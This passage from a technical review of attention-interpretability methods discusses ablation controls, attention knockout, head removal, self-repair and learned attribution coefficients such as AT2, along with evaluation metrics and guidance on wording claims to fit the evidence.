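Percentage change in probability is easier to read than the drop in log-probability, but it hardly separates large effects. A fall from 0.50 to 0.05 is a change of −90%, and a fall from 0.50 to 0.005 is a change of −99%. The corresponding drops in log-probability are 2.3 and 4.6.

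A test that removes source text can miss the output's dependence on that text if the answer's earlier tokens stay in place. In the football example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the model first answered "21 yards" and then listed all three field goals. If a test scores the list, removing the number 21 from the report may change the score little, because 21 still appears in the answer's first sentence. Scoring the first sentence instead avoids this problem.

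### Choosing control words

Removing any word can lower the probability of an answer, so the effect of removing attended words means little without a comparison. At a minimum, the comparison should use random words from the same text. Matched controls should also resemble the attended words in frequency, part of speech, number of tokens and distance from the answer.

Word frequency can affect the result of a deletion test. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) describes a head in translation models that attends to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, the head put its largest weight on the rarest word in the sentence 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up only of very common words. Rare words tend to carry more information, so deleting the words this head attends to would probably do more harm than deleting random words, even if the model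 ignored the head. Suppose the drop is 1.2 for the attended words, 0.4 for random words and 1.1 for other words of the same frequency as the attended ones. Only 0.1 of the drop is then specific to what the head attends to.

Dangal and Shakya ran a controlled test in three small models. They replaced all the prepositions in a window before a target word with newlines, and compared the drop in the target's probability with the drop from replacing the same number of random content tokens. In GPT-2, replacing prepositions lowered the probability by 0.028 on average, but the drop was larger than the control's at only 7 of 20 window lengths, so the average alone is weak evidence that prepositions matter. In OPT-1.3B, the drop was larger for prepositions at 16 of 21 window lengths. With a window of 50 tokens, for example, the probability fell by 0.094 for prepositions and 0.063 for content tokens.

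Repeating the experiment with the same settings gave estimates that differed by up to a factor of two, so small gaps between words and controls are not worth interpreting. Dangal and Shakya also point out that a newline has its own structural meaning for some tokenizers, so part of the damage may come from the newlines.

### Replacing words without breaking the text

Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word and can leave the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing a name with another name keeps the text natural, but it tests something slightly different from blanking out the name. Blanking only removes information, while a new name may also push the model toward a different answer.

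Most generative models are trained without mask tokens, so masking a word gives them unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with Steerling-8B, a model that learns to restore masked tokens and so learns to treat a mask as missing information. For other models, the best check is to try two or three replacements for each word and see whether the ranking of words stays the same.

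### Blocking attention edges

A researcher can also stop other positions from attending to a word, without changing the text. Geva and colleagues introduced this method, called attention knockout, in a 2023 paper. *Map the Flow* (2025) describes it as setting the chosen scores to $-\infty$ before the softmax, as a causal mask does. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) describes it as setting the weights to zero. The two procedures give different results if the weights are set to zero after the softmax.

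The table shows the effect of blocking "dogs" in each way in the "dogs chase cats" example.

| | "dogs" | "chase" | "cats" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.76, 0.33) |
| Score set to $-\infty$ | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | (0.27, 1.00) |
| Weight set to 0 afterwards | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.09, 0.33) |

Setting the score to $-\infty$ triples the other two weights, so the change in output reflects both the loss of "dogs" and the larger contributions from "chase" and "cats". This effect grows with the blocked weight. Blocking a sink with a weight of 0.9 makes every other weight ten times as large, which is why the test set excludes sinks. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax removes only the contribution from "dogs", but the row no longer sums to 1, which did not occur in training.

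Information can also get around a block. If a head in layer 10 is blocked from attending to "dogs", the position being updated may already hold information about "dogs" from layer 9, or may get it from "chase". If blocking one layer doesn't change the output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the token doesn't matter. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, addresses this by blocking edges across a window of neighbouring layers, and also in all layers at once.

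A wide block is more likely to do general damage, so it needs controls too. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies how a model chooses between options that each have a name and a description. It blocks one kind of edge at a time, such as those from an option's marker to its name or those from the marker to its description. Each block covers every head in either four consecutive layers or all layers. Blocking other kinds of edges in the same layers shows how much harm comes from interfering with those layers at all.

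### Removing the head

There are several ways to remove a head, and each leaves something different behind.

| Replacement for the head's output | What disappears | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the head adds | Later layers get an input unlike any in training |
| The head's average output | Whatever varies between texts | The average may resemble no real output |
| Its output on another text | Information about this text | It brings in information about the other text |
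| Its output with even attention | The head's choice of tokens | A head that usually rests on a sink now mixes in every word |

Kadem and Zheng recommend using averages rather than zeros because averages are less likely to produce unusual activations. However, the term "mean ablation" is ambiguous. They use it for averaging a head's output, while *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses it for giving every visible token an equal weight. A paper should state which method it uses.

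#### The studies of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads by replacing their outputs with zeros, without retraining. One of their models, which translated English into French, scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They removed each of the 96 heads in the part that reads the source text, one at a time. Only 8 of these removals changed the score significantly, and 4 of those 8 improved it. At their threshold of $p < 0.01$, about one head in 96 would pass by chance.

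This does not mean that the other 88 heads were useless together. To remove many heads at once, Michel and colleagues gave each head's output a multiplier $\xi_h$, normally 1, and ranked heads by how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The absolute value keeps texts where the head helps from cancelling out texts where it hurts. Removing about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's in this order caused no noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Most layers still worked adequately with only their best head, but keeping only the best head in the last layer that connects the translation to the source text lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

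Voita and colleagues removed many more heads by continuing to train the model during the removal. They put a learned gate on each of the 48 heads that read the source text in an English–Russian model, and added a penalty for open gates. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU points with 38 heads gone. But the heads kept learning during the removal, so the remaining ones could take over work from the others. The result therefore shows that the model can learn to manage with 10 of these heads, but not that the original model made no use of the other 38.

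The last heads to go were mostly ones with a recognisable pattern, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a verb's object. Voita and colleagues also found that heads with a high average maximum weight tended to be important, according to a method that traces relevance back from the output. The rare-words head was the clear exception. It was the most important head in the first layer, although its average maximum weight was low. (Kadem and Zheng's review lists heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important in this study, but the original paper ranks them among the most important.)

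Later work suggests that whether a head is redundant depends on which other heads remain. In the mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the number of removable heads is roughly the total number of heads minus the number of features the task requires. With ten heads and four features, about six could be removed, but only if one remained for each feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that a head's effect depends on the context and on which other heads are present.

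#### When other heads compensate

When two heads supply the same information, only removing both will show that the model needs it, so a test should also remove similar heads in pairs or groups.

Removing part of a model can also change how the rest behaves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later attention layer compensated after researchers disabled an earlier one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines this effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Three heads do most of the name copying. When the researchers removed them, some later heads that had contributed little began to supply the name. Two other heads, which normally lower the name's score, lowered it less, and this accounted for 39% of the compensation.

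To measure compensation, a researcher can compare the head's direct contribution to the next token's score with the fall in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 2.0 directly and removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this measure to several models, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the model partly compensated for the removal. A small effect from removing a late head is therefore poor evidence that the intact model didn't use it.

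### Learning which heads to trust

Running ablations for every text is expensive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose a method called AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which uses ablations once, to learn which heads' attention weights predict the effect of removing a piece of text. They call each piece, whether a token, a sentence or a passage, a source. For a source $s$ and an answer $Y$, each head $h$ gives one number, its total weight on the source, averaged over the answer's tokens:

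$$a_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} \alpha^{h}_{ij} \qquad\qquad \tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

The source's score $\tau(s)$ combines these numbers using one learned coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head. When all the coefficients are equal, as they are at the start of training, the method is a plain average over heads.

The training works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 texts with the model's own answers.
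2. For each answer, make 32 random ablations. Each one drops every source with a probability of one half, by masking attention to it in all layers and heads.
3. Record the probability $p$ of the original answer each time, as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the sources left in correlate as closely as possible with the recorded values.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then needs no ablations.

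Dropping random halves of the sources can detect redundant sources, which deleting one source at a time misses. If two sentences each contain the full answer, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both score 0. With random ablations, the model can still answer whenever a given sentence is kept, but only half the time when it is dropped, so the best linear fit gives each sentence half of the credit. These scores correctly predict a large drop when both sentences are removed, although they overstate the harm from removing one.

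#### Two measures of success

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources, so it tests only the top of the ranking. They use $k = 5$ in their experiments. To test all the scores, they use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They remove many random sets of sources and compute the rank correlation, across these ablations, between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the actual probability of the answer.

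For example, suppose sentences A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. Keeping A and B gives a sum of 3, A and C gives 2, and B and C gives 1. If the answer's probabilities in these cases are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the probabilities are in the same order as the sums, so the LDS is 1. If the two highest probabilities were swapped, the LDS would be 0.5.

#### Results

The tests used 400 examples from each of six datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news and answered questions about documents, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned in writing before answering. AT2 beat plain averaging of attention and a gradient method throughout. Fitting a separate linear model to each example gave results similar to AT2's, but needed at least 32 runs of the language model per example.

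Plain averaging worked poorly in Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 did well. On the football question, averaging scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest, while AT2 and 256 ablations both identified tokens related to the field goals. *RCStat* (2025) similarly finds that one well-chosen head concentrates on the right number in a text, while the mean over the layer's heads also highlights several unrelated tokens.

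The coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions also worked on specific tasks, and those learned for tokens also worked for sentences. Scoring an answer took less than half as long as one ordinary run of the model, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers on HotpotQA, where most of the passages are distractors.

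These results are the best evidence that attention can indicate importance. The attention weights of individual heads contain information about which words the answer depends on, and averaging over heads obscures much of it. The results do not show that a head with a large coefficient itself affects the answer, since it may attend to the same words as the heads that do.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that the scores ignore interactions between sources and may reflect evidence for words the model didn't output. For example, if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably attend to evidence for both, although only one word appears in the answer.

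#### The extension to images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason in writing about an image. The method divides the image into regions that roughly match objects and learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples, each with 32 random masks. The table gives averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B.

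| Score for each region | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Attention averaged over heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance traced back through the model | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

If the drops are in natural logs, removing the top five regions cuts the probability to about 37% of its original value with learned coefficients, 75% with averaged attention and 90% with random scores.

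Random scores have an LDS of 0.31 rather than 0, probably because the scores are positive, so leaving more regions in the image raises both the sum of their scores and the probability of the answer. Averaged attention has an LDS only 0.09 higher than random scores, while the learned coefficients' LDS is 0.41 higher.

The coefficients depended on the task more than AT2's seemed to. Their average LDS across the five kinds of task was 0.61 after training on mathematics alone and 0.72 after training on a mixture. The training set for such coefficients should include texts like the ones to be explained.

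### Raising attention instead of removing it

Dangal and Shakya tried the opposite intervention. They suspected that function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model keep track of earlier text. If attention to these words is what matters, more of it should help. They added a bonus to the scores of all function words, in every layer and head:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + B_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il} + B_l}}, \qquad B_j = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

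The largest bonus, $\delta = 2$, raised average attention to function words five tokens back by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The change didn't significantly improve LLaMA-3.2-1B or GPT-2, and it made LLaMA-3.2-3B worse. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances offset small losses at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's behavior but doesn't determine its performance.

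The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion broadly. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and each LLaMA result comes from two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They give no figure for the rise in GPT-2. The intervention may also have been weak. A bonus of 2 multiplies the exponential of a word's attention score by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so a rise of only 16–24% is hard to explain unless the rows that supplied most of this attention already gave around 80% of their weight to function words.

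The output measure is also unclear, because the paper reports effects in percentage points of "degradation", a term it defines as the fall in attention with distance but also uses for worse predictions. Even a clean null result would show only that extra attention doesn't help, since a model can depend on the attention it already gives a word without gaining anything from more.

#### Does attention at a distance predict retrieval?

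In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya gave models four facts about people with invented names, separated by filler text, and then a cue for one of them. A trial counted as a success if the right name ranked above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance.

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in attention from distance 5 to 80 | 92% | 90% | 82% |
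| Success at distance 10 | 14.5% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| Success at distance 80 | 10.0% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

LLaMA's attention falls more steeply than OPT's, and LLaMA retrieves fewer names. That is the result to expect if attention and retrieval are linked, although Dangal and Shakya argue that it is the opposite. All three models are in the expected order at distance 80, but comparing three models that differ in size and training can't show whether the two are linked.

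The better evidence for their view comes from comparing results within each of the two larger models, where success rose with distance while average attention fell. But as they acknowledge, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made the right name easier to pick out.

### Testing scores on generated text

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) find a problem with a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. The test favors methods that give every word a high score, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 17 with attention, and random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 versus 0.052).

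Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They then average the results over many values of $\pi$. In Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, last-layer attention now beat random scores on their version of sufficiency (0.49 versus 0.43 in one model and 0.46 versus 0.37 in the other). On comprehensiveness, it was no better than random in one model (0.77 versus 0.78) and barely better in the other (0.51 versus 0.50). This agrees with the older finding that highly attended words are often enough for a prediction without being necessary.

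Huang and Chan also remove words while keeping the attention weights fixed at their original values. This measures the effect of losing the words' content alone, whereas in the ordinary version the model can also redirect its attention to the remaining words.

A model's own knowledge causes another problem. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero, because the model would have given the same answer without it. The top-$k$ drop and LDS can't detect this, since both rely on removal too. Trinh and colleagues measure accuracy instead, and separate two questions:

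$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}} \qquad\qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

In Llama 3 8B, the passage that one method ranked highest had a utility of 0.46, meaning that it alone gave nearly half of the benefit of the full context. Its removal impact was 0.06, so the other passages could almost replace it.

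Trinh and colleagues also compared each method's rankings before and after training the model on some of the source material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They call such scores unfaithful. But if importance means the effect of removing a passage, the passage's score should fall once the model can answer without it. The result is a reason not to conclude from a low score that a passage does not support the answer.

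*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from a prompt and has the same limitation, because models can still write plausible text from memory. It also treats low comprehensiveness as good, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention, so comparing scores across papers requires checking whether higher or lower is better.

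When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a sentence in the prompt may affect the answer only through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a graph of attributions for such cases. In tests that involved deleting sentences from the prompts of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, adding the graph improved all five underlying methods in every comparison.

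### How to word a claim

The table matches wording to evidence, with a head that attends to names as the example.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Average attention weights, with sinks reported separately | "The head attends mostly to names in this corpus." |
| Contribution weights or a similar measure | "Names supply much of the head's output." |
| Attention scores predict ablations on new texts | "Attention to a word in these heads predicts how much its removal matters." |
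| Replacing names does more harm than replacing matched words | "The answer depends on the names." |
| Removing the head does harm | "The model uses this head for this task." |
| Blocking the head's attention to names does more harm than blocking its attention to matched words | "The answer depends partly on this head's attention to names." |
| Removing the head has no measurable effect | "The model can do this task without the head." |

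Saying that a head's attention to names "drives the output" suggests that it is the main cause. To support that, a researcher would have to show that blocking this attention removes most of the effect of replacing the names. They can safely call the attention "important" only if they also state what they removed and what changed. A complete claim might read: "On 500 new questions, blocking this head's attention to names lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 0.4 more than blocking its attention to words of similar frequency did."
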